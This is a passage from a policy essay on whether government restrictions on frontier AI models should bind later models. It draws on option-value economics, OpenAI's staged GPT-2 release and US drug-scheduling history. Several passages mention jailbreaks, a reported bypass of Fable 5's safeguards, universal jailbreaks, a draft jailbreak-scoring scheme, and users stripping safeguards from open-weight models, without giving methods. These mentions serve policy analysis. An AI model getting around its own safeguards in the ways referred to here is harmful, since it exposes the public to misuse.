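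Officials can also easily set *s* too high. If another tool can find the same software flaw but needs a skilled operator and a week of work, the new model still adds to the harm. Officials should also leave out tools that they could restrict. Two American companies with equally dangerous unreleased models can't each cite the other's as a reason for approval. A foreign model whose weights are already on thousands of computers does count, because no American official can withdraw it.

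### The price of holding a line

Competition makes needless blocks more harmful, which raises *B*. Stratfor judged in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad. According to O'Brien, Stamos told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". In the earlier example, raising *B* from 1 to 1.5 was enough to get the 7% model approved, even if no other tool could do the same harm.

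These costs probably grow the longer a restriction lasts, because customers who move to another supplier may not come back. They also grow with the number of companies affected. The June order hurt Anthropic but gave its American rivals a chance to win its customers, whereas a ceiling on all frontier models would give the whole industry a reason to lobby against it. Congress has already accepted part of the industry's case, declaring in the U.S. Code that controls imposed by one country on items widely available abroad are generally less effective and that the government should limit their use.

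Rivalry with China can also be a reason to keep a restriction. Lutnick justified his order by citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and an official who let that happen would be heavily blamed. The rivalry therefore raises *A* as well as *B*. It favours release most clearly when Chinese developers already have comparable models.

### OpenAI's reversal on GPT-2

AI companies had already seen one well-known limit lapse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company released a small version with 124 million parameters, or weights, and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model*, 2019). Some AI researchers called the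 decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

In May OpenAI moved to what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching how people used them. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The research it cited in August included a study by two of its partners at Cornell University, in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. But it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI said it would probably release the full model in a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind.

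Meanwhile, other developers also withheld models. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of Grover, a similar model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, which it described as equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. This was a small de facto ceiling, because AI21 Labs matched its release to what others had already published even though no law required it to.

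The ceiling lasted less than a year. Other developers released larger models after August, and OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November. It did so largely because it judged that the full model added little to the version already public and that determined people could build such a model without its help. Readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text only about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low for the detector to work alone.

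OpenAI dropped its limit on model size within nine months. A government couldn't have done this as easily, because OpenAI had set the limit itself and needed nobody's permission to drop it, and the worst uses it discussed were propaganda, spam and phishing, not attacks on hospitals or power grids. But the company didn't go back to publishing everything. It sold access to its next large model, GPT-3, and kept the weights private, partly for commercial reasons. In June 2026, seven years after setting the original limit, it used phased release again, offering GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved customers before everyone else.

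### Whether officials will count other tools

All this may matter little to an official who never estimates *s*. Proving what is available elsewhere can be slow and contentious, as the Commerce Department found during the Cold War. Congress had told the government not to control goods that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, unless the president decided that national security required it. To lift a control on this ground, Commerce had to show that a foreign product was as good as the American one, that the bloc could get it, that it didn't come from the United States, and that there was enough of it to meet the bloc's military needs.

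GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, found that Commerce had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Those nine took 16 months on average, although the law and regulations envisaged 90 days. Commerce lifted controls because of foreign availability in only two cases, for a type of saw used on silicon wafers and a type of laser detector. It was reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department opposed. Commerce officials told the auditors that Defense often disputed findings that a product was available abroad, but had never disputed a finding that it wasn't. The controls stayed in place while the two departments argued, as if *s* were zero.

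A president can also let officials ignore *s*. In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, President Clinton (1996) determined that encryption exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. He exempted those products from the foreign-availability rules, so the Commerce Secretary could consider availability but did not have to act on it. Blame also may not work as the formula assumes, because after an attack with an approved model, journalists may not care that another model would have worked as well. Anthropic argued from the start that other models could do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, but Commerce lifted the controls only after the company had trained a new classifier and made its promises.

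The best reply is that *s* is much easier to estimate for AI models than it was for factory goods. In the 1980s, Commerce's analysts visited foreign manufacturers, attended trade fairs and collected product brochures. CAISI can give a new model and its publicly available rivals the same tasks and compare the results, as Anthropic did in June. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the supply is clearly large enough. Officials also don't need a precise figure. For the 7% model and a 5% line, they need only conclude that about three-tenths of the harm would happen anyway. The U.S. Code still requires a process for assessing whether foreign items make a control ineffective, and BIS accepts claims that they do. However, the exemption from ordinary court review would make it hard for a company to challenge a refusal.

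Officials who refuse to count *s* may still feel its effects through *B*, because customers complain more about losing a model when foreigners can use one just as good. That pressure is weaker before a model's release, but a deadline for the officials' comparison would work even then. By the time the auditors reported in 1988, the House and Senate had each passed a bill that would drop the licence requirement if Commerce failed to publish its finding on time. Under such a rule, officials could no longer keep a restriction by leaving the comparison unfinished.

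## The case that a first restriction should bind later models

Someone could accept that restrictions tend to outlive their reasons and still want the first one to last. They would argue that once the government has restricted a model for what it can do, later models with the same abilities should meet the same restriction, even when companies complain. The main argument is that, as Hoefer put it, "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". If officials needlessly delay a safe model, they can approve it next month, but they can't retrieve a dangerous one that people have already copied.

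### The value of waiting

Economists worked out when this argument holds by studying decisions about land. A planner can postpone cutting down a forest but can't undo it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who expects to learn more should count the ability to decide later as a benefit of waiting. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result while studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

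Economists call the extra benefit option value, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it in a few steps. Let *D* be the land's future benefit if the planner develops it and *P* its future benefit if the planner preserves it, and write E for the average over everything that might happen. A planner who must settle the matter today gets the larger of E[*D*] and E[*P*]. A planner who waits for the facts can pick the larger of *D* and *P* whatever happens, which on average yields E[max(*D*, *P*)]. The option value is the difference:

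E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]).

It is never negative, because a planner who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

Suppose an official must decide whether to release a new AI model. Releasing it yields 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10%. Refusing it yields 0. The official can also find out whether it is safe before deciding, but waiting subtracts 3 for testing and lost use.

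Release now: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 3 = 6

This assumes that waiting loses 3 whether or not the model is dangerous. If delaying a dangerous model loses nothing, because nobody should have been using it, waiting is worth 0.9 × (10 − 3), or 6.3.

With a 10% chance of danger, releasing the model now is a bad bet even without considering option value. At 5%, releasing now is worth 4.5 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it, but waiting is worth 6.5. With these figures, the ordinary analysis favours release whenever the chance of danger is below about 9%, but waiting is better than immediate release whenever the chance is above 3%.

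Option value can still be small compared with the other quantities in a decision. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) used partly hypothetical figures to estimate it for a tract of Mexican mountain land where a wild relative of corn grows. The expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, while the option value was $0.328 billion. OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than getting the ordinary values right. For AI models, too, the guesses of 10% and −100 probably matter more than any adjustment for option value.

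### When waiting doesn't pay

The result changes if the official learns nothing by waiting, or if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

| Situation | Release now | Wait | Refuse for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | −1 | 6 | 0 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| A rival releases anyway | −1 | −4 | −10 |

In the second row, the official has lost 3 by waiting and still faces the same bad bet, so the best remaining choice is to refuse. Refusing at the start would have avoided that loss. Anyone who defends a restriction on the grounds of option value therefore has to say what officials will learn while it lasts. The tests needn't be perfect. If they never fail a safe model, waiting is better than refusing outright as long as they catch more than 40% of dangerous models, and it is worth 4 if they catch 80%.

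In the third row, a dangerous model does its damage whatever the official decides, so waiting only adds the loss from delay. If *s* is again the share of the harm that would happen anyway, waiting prevents an average loss of 10(1 − *s*) but adds a loss of 3, so it is better than immediate release only if *s* is below 0.7. *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumed in June that other frontier models were "no more than a few months behind" and open-source models less than a year. If he was right, a restriction of a few months could do some good, but one of several years would be hard to defend on these grounds.

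This is also a reason to bind every developer. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, said after the shutdown that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market", according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). If officials restrict one American company but not its equally capable rivals, they raise *s*. A rule covering every American developer would avoid this, though it wouldn't stop a foreign one.

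The theory also assumes that the planner learns just as much by waiting as by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann call this "a very important assumption", and it suits wild corn, which botanists can study only if nobody ploughs it up. It suits AI less well, because some weaknesses may appear only once many people use a model. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet officials learned of the Amazon bypass only afterwards. Releasing a model to selected partners could reveal some weaknesses at less risk, but Fisher and Hanemann's proof covers only a choice between full development and none, so it doesn't settle how large a partial release should be.

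### How much of a release is irreversible

When officials recalled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take them down, Axios reported. It could do so because both ran on machines it controlled. If it had published the weights, no order could have brought back the copies. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) draws a similar distinction in its model of companies' own release decisions, between patches they can easily reverse and rarer steps they can't. The case for waiting is much stronger for downloadable weights than for a hosted model. But a hosted model can still do permanent damage before anyone switches it off, because attackers keep the exploits it has written and competitors keep the answers they have collected for distillation.

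Delay can do permanent damage too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complained that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. If criminals exploit a flaw that a hospital's security team would have found first with Mythos 5, approving the model a month later cannot undo the attack. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* gives "Not safety, that's for sure" as its answer to what the shutdown had achieved.

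These losses count against waiting. In the 5% example, immediate release is better once the total losses from waiting exceed 5. Someone who thinks defenders gain as much from these models as attackers do could accept all of Arrow and Fisher's reasoning and still want the model released immediately.

### Fairness, planning and pressure

People who want the rule to last also have reasons that don't depend on irreversibility, such as equal treatment. If the government restricts one company's model, it seems unfair to let a competitor sell another that can do the same things. Anthropic wrote on the day the controls ended that rules should be "applied equally across frontier model developers". In practice, the government treated the two companies somewhat equally. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos, according to CP24's *OpenAI to limit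 GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026), and OpenAI agreed to a limited release. But the Commerce Department had given Anthropic an order, while the White House made a request of OpenAI.

Fairness requires the same rule for both companies, but the government could apply one by restricting both models or by releasing both. Anthropic used equal treatment to argue against the June order, saying that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. It is also unclear which models count as alike. Under a marginal-risk test, a model that matches Mythos 5 two years later may be a different case, because many other tools may match it too by then.

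Developers also need to plan, because they can't recover the money spent training a frontier model if officials then forbid its sale. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, found that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so governments that want more such investment should keep their policies stable and credible. A company might prefer a strict but predictable rule to a lenient one that may change after training. The day after the shutdown, Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, called for a regulatory system with "a more stable equilibrium".

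Stability helps only if developers know what the rule is. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA has authority to set the standards and to decide which models meet them. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. If Commerce had kept its June restriction and applied it to every later model, the rule would have lasted, but developers could not have known in advance which models it covered.

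A settled rule might also protect officials from lobbying. When Amazon had concerns about Fable 5, it took them to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large American banks planned to use it. Axios warned that without a standard process, the future of AI may depend on "who can get the government's attention first". Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown University research centre, said companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", so there will be pressure to rush any check done just before release. She favours assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near.

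But companies can lobby for a first restriction as well as against it, and once officials have bound themselves to it, whoever influenced them first keeps the advantage. Companies with approved models may want the rule to stay because it hinders newcomers. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed strict federal rules, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

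Amodei made that proposal on 10 June, two days before his own company received Lutnick's letter. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's technical inspections of aircraft. Amodei supports binding rules, but his company objected that the June order didn't come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, who heads a bipartisan political group that supports AI safety, similarly told CNN that the government may recall dangerous models, but only with "transparency and basic fairness".

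### Whether a hasty decision should bind anyone

Even supporters of binding rules therefore have reason not to treat the June order as one. Officials had little time and thin evidence, and Rozenshtein, though sympathetic to their legal case, called the facts murky. If officials apply such a decision to every later model, they repeat any mistake in it.

The theory of option value makes this objection stronger. Fisher explains that information is valuable only because the decision maker is free to act on it. In the first example, waiting is worth 6 because the official releases the model whenever it turns out to be safe. Suppose instead that there is a chance *q* that the restriction stays even then, perhaps because the official fears blame. With a 5% chance of danger, waiting is now worth

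9.5(1 − *q*) − 3,

which is below the 4.5 from immediate release once *q* is above about 21%. So the more likely a restriction is to outlast the evidence for it, the weaker the case for imposing it. Arrow and Fisher's result supports a pause that ends when the facts are in, and a restriction that nobody can lift is itself an irreversible decision.

Supporters can reply that later models should have to meet the same safeguard standard, while the capability allowed on the market keeps rising. A developer could then release a model stronger than Mythos 5 if its safeguards passed the same test, much as Fable 5 returned with better safeguards and its abilities intact. Supporters would still get much of what they want, because every developer would face the same published test and could prepare for it, and officials would have a reason to turn down a company that failed. If the first decision was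 wrong about the model, the mistake would also do less harm.

To use such a standard, officials would need a way to compare jailbreaks. Anthropic has been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Because the first score depends on what other tools can do, the same jailbreak would be rated less serious as those tools improved.

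Holding the standard constant means that safeguards have to improve as capabilities do, though. Suppose safeguards fail to stop 1% of serious attempts at misuse, and each failure does 100 units of harm. The average harm per attempt is 1. If each failure of a stronger model would do 300 units of harm, the developer has to cut failures to about 0.33% to keep the average at 1. Anthropic, however, expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. The reply also fails for models with downloadable weights, because users can strip out the safeguards. Officials would have to judge what those models can do without any protection, and a limit on capability might be the only kind they could enforce.

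## Drug scheduling and the burden of undoing a first decision

Weak evidence leaves a product on the market if officials must prove that it is dangerous, but keeps it off if supporters must prove that it is safe and useful. American drug regulators have worked under both arrangements for more than fifty years, so their record helps to show whether restrictions last because of the burden of proof or for some other reason.

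### The five schedules

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in 1970. It sorted drugs into five schedules, with the tightest controls on Schedule I, whose drugs doctors can't prescribe. The U.S. Code sets these criteria:

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Risk of dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None, and no accepted safety under medical supervision | Not a criterion | Heroin, LSD |
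| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Severe | Fentanyl, cocaine |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical, or high psychological | Ketamine |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Diazepam |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Pregabalin |

A drug with a modest potential for abuse and no accepted medical use fits none of these rows. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has kept such drugs in Schedule I, on the grounds that every other schedule requires a medical use. The most important phrase is therefore "currently accepted medical use," which Congress didn't define.

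The Attorney General has the authority to schedule drugs and delegates it to the DEA. Before the DEA adds a drug to a schedule or moves it to another, it normally has to ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a medical and scientific evaluation. HHS's findings on those matters bind the DEA, and if HHS recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA can't control it. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* (2025) traces this arrangement to doctors and scientists who worried in 1970 about giving law enforcement final authority over scheduling.

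Congress's auditors at GAO found in 2026 that the DEA had sided with HHS in all 84 cases that reached a final decision (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*). That figure leaves out stalled cases, and the existing restriction stays in force while a case is stalled.

Under the DEA's hearing rules, whoever proposes a change has the burden of proof. For a new drug, that is usually the DEA. But Congress wrote the first list itself, without requiring findings about each drug, and provided that the list would stand "unless and until amended". Anyone who wanted to move a drug on that list therefore had to prove that it should be moved.

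### Fifty years of cannabis in Schedule I

Cannabis was on the first Schedule I list, and the health department meant its placement to be provisional. In August 1970 Roger Egeberg, the assistant secretary for health, told Congress that there was still a "considerable void" in knowledge about the drug. He recommended keeping it there "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway".

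Congress also set up a commission to study cannabis, and President Nixon chose Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania, to chair it. In March 1972 the Shafer Commission recommended ending criminal penalties for possessing small amounts for personal use, but Nixon rejected the advice. The commission had focused on how the law should treat users and didn't settle which schedule was right. Its report was still the obvious occasion to review the provisional listing, but Congress hadn't required a review or given the listing an end date.

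Two months later the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned the government to take cannabis off the schedules or move it to Schedule V. The DEA's predecessor refused to consider the petition because it thought a 1961 drug treaty left it no choice. NORML sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington sent the matter back to officials three times between 1974 and 1980. The DEA opened a hearing on cannabis's medical use in 1986.

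Francis Young, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, ran that hearing. An administrative law judge hears evidence within an agency and recommends a decision, which the head of the agency can reject. In September 1988 Young recommended Schedule II for cannabis. He thought it was enough that a significant minority of doctors accepted it as a treatment, such as for chemotherapy nausea. John Lawn, the head of the DEA, rejected the petition in December 1989, more than 17 years after NORML filed it.

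Lawn had used an eight-part test of accepted medical use. In 1991 the appeals court asked the DEA to explain parts of it, since a drug that doctors can't prescribe could hardly be in general medical use. Lawn's successor, Robert Bonner, answered in 1992 with a five-part test, and a drug had to pass every part:

- Chemists know the drug's chemistry and can reproduce it.
- There are adequate safety studies.
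- Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works.
- Qualified experts accept it.
- The scientific evidence is widely available.

The court upheld this version in *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1994). It accepted that the DEA could prefer controlled studies to the testimony of doctors and patients. The DEA later refused other petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016.

### Why the proof was so hard to produce

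The five-part test is close to what a drug company has to show before it can sell a new medicine, and it isn't obviously unfair. But Schedule I made the third part much harder to pass. To study cannabis in people, scientists needed a special DEA registration and federal approval of their plans. Until 2021 they could legally get the plant from only one American grower, a University of Mississippi farm under contract to the government. Between 1999 and 2015, privately funded studies had to go through an extra federal review. Because doctors couldn't prescribe cannabis, they had none of the usual records of how a medicine performs.

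Obstacles like these can keep a restriction in place for a long time even if officials are entirely fair. Suppose a drug has a real medical use, and researchers have a 20% chance of proving it in any year if the drug is easy to study. The chance that they still haven't proved it after ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the restriction cuts their yearly chance to 4%, the chance that they still have no proof after ten years rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, and the average wait grows from five years to 25. These numbers are invented, but they show how every official who reviews the drug could honestly report that the proof is missing.

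Officials have conceded part of this. When acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved some cannabis to Schedule III in April 2026, he said the move "allows for research on the safety and efficacy of this substance", according to JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions*.

Schedule I wasn't the only obstacle, though. Nobody can patent the cannabis plant itself, so companies would have had little reason to pay for large trials of it even if it had been in Schedule II.

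The developer of a restricted AI model is in a better position than the cannabis researchers were, because it still has the model and can keep testing it, as Anthropic did in June. But it can't collect evidence from ordinary use during a shutdown. If officials required that evidence before allowing a release, the restriction would block the evidence needed to lift it, as happened with cannabis.

### How cannabis began to move

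HHS eventually changed the test. President Biden asked HHS and the DEA in October 2022 to review the scheduling of cannabis, and in August 2023 HHS recommended Schedule III. The Drug Enforcement and Policy Center's *Timeline of Federal Marijuana Rescheduling 2022-2026* (2026) describes the test HHS used as a new, two-part inquiry. HHS first asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience of using the drug in state-authorised programmes. If so, it asked whether credible scientific support existed for at least one of those uses. In April 2024 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the DEA's five-part test was too narrow and that a drug could qualify under the new one.

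Under the new test, HHS could count experience that the DEA had dismissed. Forty states had legalised medical cannabis over three decades, according to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). Cannabis stayed in Schedule I throughout, so much of the evidence that helped to move it came from people who were breaking federal law. HHS also found that cannabis had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II, which it thought especially notable because very strong products were widely available.

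In May 2024 the Justice Department proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. It still hadn't finished on 18 December 2025, when President Trump told the Attorney General to complete the move as fast as possible (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana*, 2025). In April 2026 Trump complained that officials were "slow-walking" it, according to the FDA Law Blog. Within days Blanche had split the rescheduling into two parts.

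Blanche immediately moved two categories to Schedule III: medicines containing cannabis that are approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and cannabis covered by a state medical licence. Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* notes that all other cannabis, including cannabis bought for recreation, stayed in Schedule I. Blanche relied on a clause that lets the Attorney General choose the schedule he thinks best for meeting treaty obligations, "without regard to the findings" the Act otherwise requires. Government lawyers were already arguing over that clause in 1972, when officials cited the treaty as their reason for not considering NORML's petition.

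The rest went to a new hearing, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts for eleven days of it. This time the DEA was proposing the change, so it carried the burden that had once been NORML's. In August the DEA asked the judge, Derek Julius, to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III (Hasse, 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*). Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard* reported that opponents attacked HHS's new test and that a DEA lawyer replied that they couldn't challenge it at the hearing.

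The opponents then tried to introduce the auditors' report, which criticised how the two agencies handle scheduling. Julius paused the case on 29 September to consider it. On 22 October he refused to reopen the hearing but let the parties file more briefs (NORML, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*, 2026). By 6 November both sides had filed their final briefs and were waiting for his recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026).

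Even the part that Blanche moved could still be undone in court. In May, Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked the appeals court in Washington to review the move (*Petition for Review*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court refused to block it while hearing a challenge from a drug-testing association and a pharmaceutical company (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026).

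### MDMA's eight weeks off the list

MDMA, also known as ecstasy, was still legal in the early 1980s, when some American psychotherapists gave it to patients and other people took it at parties. In July 1984, the DEA proposed putting it in Schedule I. Therapists and researchers objected and asked for a hearing.

The DEA banned MDMA from 1 July 1985 without waiting for the result. It used a power that Congress had just given the Attorney General to put a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. For such an order, officials have to consider only three factors, all about abuse and public health, of the eight they weigh for a permanent listing.

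In May 1986 Judge Young recommended placing MDMA in Schedule III. Lawn overruled him, as he later did in the cannabis case, and made the Schedule I listing permanent that November. His main reason was that the FDA had never approved MDMA, which he took as proof that it had no accepted medical use.

Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist, challenged the DEA's placement of MDMA in Schedule I. In *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled that the lack of FDA approval didn't prove a drug had no accepted medical use, because a drug may lack approval simply because nobody has applied for it. The judges cancelled the listing and told the DEA to reconsider. According to the DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2025), MDMA came off the schedules on 27 January 1988 and returned to Schedule I on 23 March. By then, DEA Administrator John Lawn had written a new eight-part test for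 accepted medical use, which he applied to cannabis the following year.

Grinspoon successfully challenged Lawn's reason, but the DEA still had the power to decide and needed only a different reason, much like the agencies in the Supreme Court cases on policy changes. The MDMA case also shows how a rule made for one restricted item can be applied to another, since Lawn devised the test for a party drug and then used it on a petition about cancer patients.

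The emergency listing does not explain all of this, however. The DEA had proposed Schedule I a year earlier and never seems to have wavered. Even if it had waited for the hearing, Lawn would probably have overruled Young. The MDMA case is better evidence that an agency sticks to its view than that the first restriction caused the later ones.

Schedule I also did not make research on MDMA impossible. A non-profit group spent decades raising money for it, and researchers eventually completed two large trials of MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another trial. MDMA had been in Schedule I for most of four decades by the time the debate was about the quality of the evidence.

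### Judging new drugs by old ones

Cannabis and MDMA hardly change over decades, but each new AI model differs from the last, so AI models are more like designer drugs, which chemists make by altering a banned molecule just enough to fall outside the list of controlled drugs. Congress responded to designer drugs with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. Under the Act, a new substance is an analogue if its structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug and it has, or the seller claims it has, a similar or greater effect on the nervous system. Courts treat an analogue sold for human consumption as a Schedule I drug.

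The listed drug serves as a reference for judging similar drugs, much as a reference model would for AI. A similar rule for AI based on Mythos 5 would turn a de facto ceiling into a legal one. A new drug can even be treated more strictly than the drug it resembles. For example, fentanyl is in Schedule II because hospitals use it, but an illicit analogue of fentanyl counts as Schedule I.

The 1986 act is narrower in practice than it looks. Prosecutors have to prove the similarity to a jury in each case, and chemists often disagree about what counts as similar. The act also exempts drugs that the FDA has approved or cleared for a particular trial. The DEA still lists new substances one by one, partly because prosecutions are so laborious.

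In February 2018 the DEA went further and temporarily put a whole class, "fentanyl-related substances," into Schedule I. The class covers any compound a chemist could get from fentanyl by making one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. A compound is covered even if officials don't know what it does to the body or whether anyone has made it. PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §811* explains that an ordinary temporary order lasts two years, plus one more if a permanent listing is in progress. Congress repeatedly extended this one, then made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025.

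The class listing shifted the burden of proof. Before 2018 the DEA had to justify restricting each new relative of fentanyl. Now a scientist who finds a harmless one, or one that might reverse overdoses, has to persuade the government to remove it from the schedule. Congress seems to have seen the problem, because in the same act it eased some of the rules for research on Schedule I drugs.

There was still a strong case for the class. Illicit fentanyl and related drugs were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and listing each variant after it had started killing people was too slow. But defining a class by chemical structure also shows chemists which drugs it leaves out. The DEA's list has 19 temporary listings, between August 2020 and October 2025, of nitazenes, powerful opioids that the fentanyl class doesn't cover because they have a different molecular skeleton. The class may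 not have pushed chemists towards nitazenes, but it couldn't stop them from making the drugs. An AI rule that picked out models by size or design, rather than by what they can do, would have the same weakness.

### What the DEA's list adds up to

The DEA's chronological list runs from 1971 to November 2025. An approximate count of its entries gives these totals:

| Type of action | Number |
|---|---|
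| First listings | 279 |
| Temporary orders among those first listings | 132 |
| Moves to a stricter schedule | 16 |
| Moves to a looser schedule | 10 |
| Removals | 20 |

The 20 removals include MDMA's eight weeks off the schedules, a temporary listing that lapsed, and a 1997 proposal to remove the diet drug fenfluramine, which the DEA later withdrew. Excluding these three cases leaves 17 removals.

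For drugs already on the list, the DEA relaxed controls 27 times and tightened them 16 times, which isn't what one would expect if precedent worked as a simple ratchet. The list also had 279 additions, but comparing these with the 27 relaxations doesn't show that drugs go on ten times as easily as they come off. Chemists keep inventing drugs, so the list would grow even if officials reviewed every old entry fairly.

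The 27 relaxations are an odd collection, though. Twelve of them removed a substance from Schedule II, and nine of those 12 concerned opioid blockers or tracers for brain scans. Schedule II covers most substances derived from opium or coca, whatever their effects on the body. It therefore included naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdoses; naloxegol, a relative of naloxone that treats constipation caused by opioid painkillers; and ioflupane, a tracer made from cocaine that doctors use to diagnose Parkinson's disease. In 2015 the DEA took naloxegol and ioflupane off the schedules, each within about a hundred days of proposing it. The DEA was correcting an overly broad category and didn't have to admit that anyone had misjudged either drug.

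Drugs leave Schedule I much less often. The list has seven moves from Schedule I to a looser schedule, the last in 1993, all for medical or veterinary products. The only drug that went straight from Schedule I to no control and stayed uncontrolled was dextrorphan, a relative of a common cough medicine, in 1976.

Dronabinol, the best known of the seven, is a synthetic version of THC, the main intoxicating ingredient of cannabis. A company sold it in capsules as Marinol to treat nausea from chemotherapy. After the FDA approved Marinol, the DEA moved it to Schedule II in May 1986 and to Schedule III in July 1999, but kept cannabis itself in Schedule I.

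Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine extracted from cannabis, left Schedule I even faster. The FDA approved it in June 2018, the DEA put it in Schedule V that September, and it came off the schedules altogether in August 2020. The list records its placement in Schedule V as a new listing, not a move down from Schedule I. A count of downward moves therefore misses some exits from Schedule I, especially when only one product containing the drug was moved.

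The temporary listings are better evidence for a ratchet. They end on a set date unless someone renews or replaces them. Of the 132, the DEA later made 96 permanent, and Congress did the same for at least eight more. Twenty-two were still in effect in November 2025. Only three clearly lapsed for good, so about 97% of those with a known outcome became permanent. Congress has also extended the maximum length of a temporary listing, from 18 months when the DEA used one on MDMA to three years now.

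Even a rate of 97% doesn't prove that the first decision caused the second. The DEA uses these orders mainly against drugs that are turning up in overdoses and that no company wants to sell, so a fair review would probably have kept most of them banned anyway. One of the exceptions suggests that reviews can change the outcome. In September 2002 the DEA temporarily banned two stimulants, BZP and TFMPP, on the same day. Eighteen months later it made the ban on BZP permanent and let the ban on TFMPP expire.

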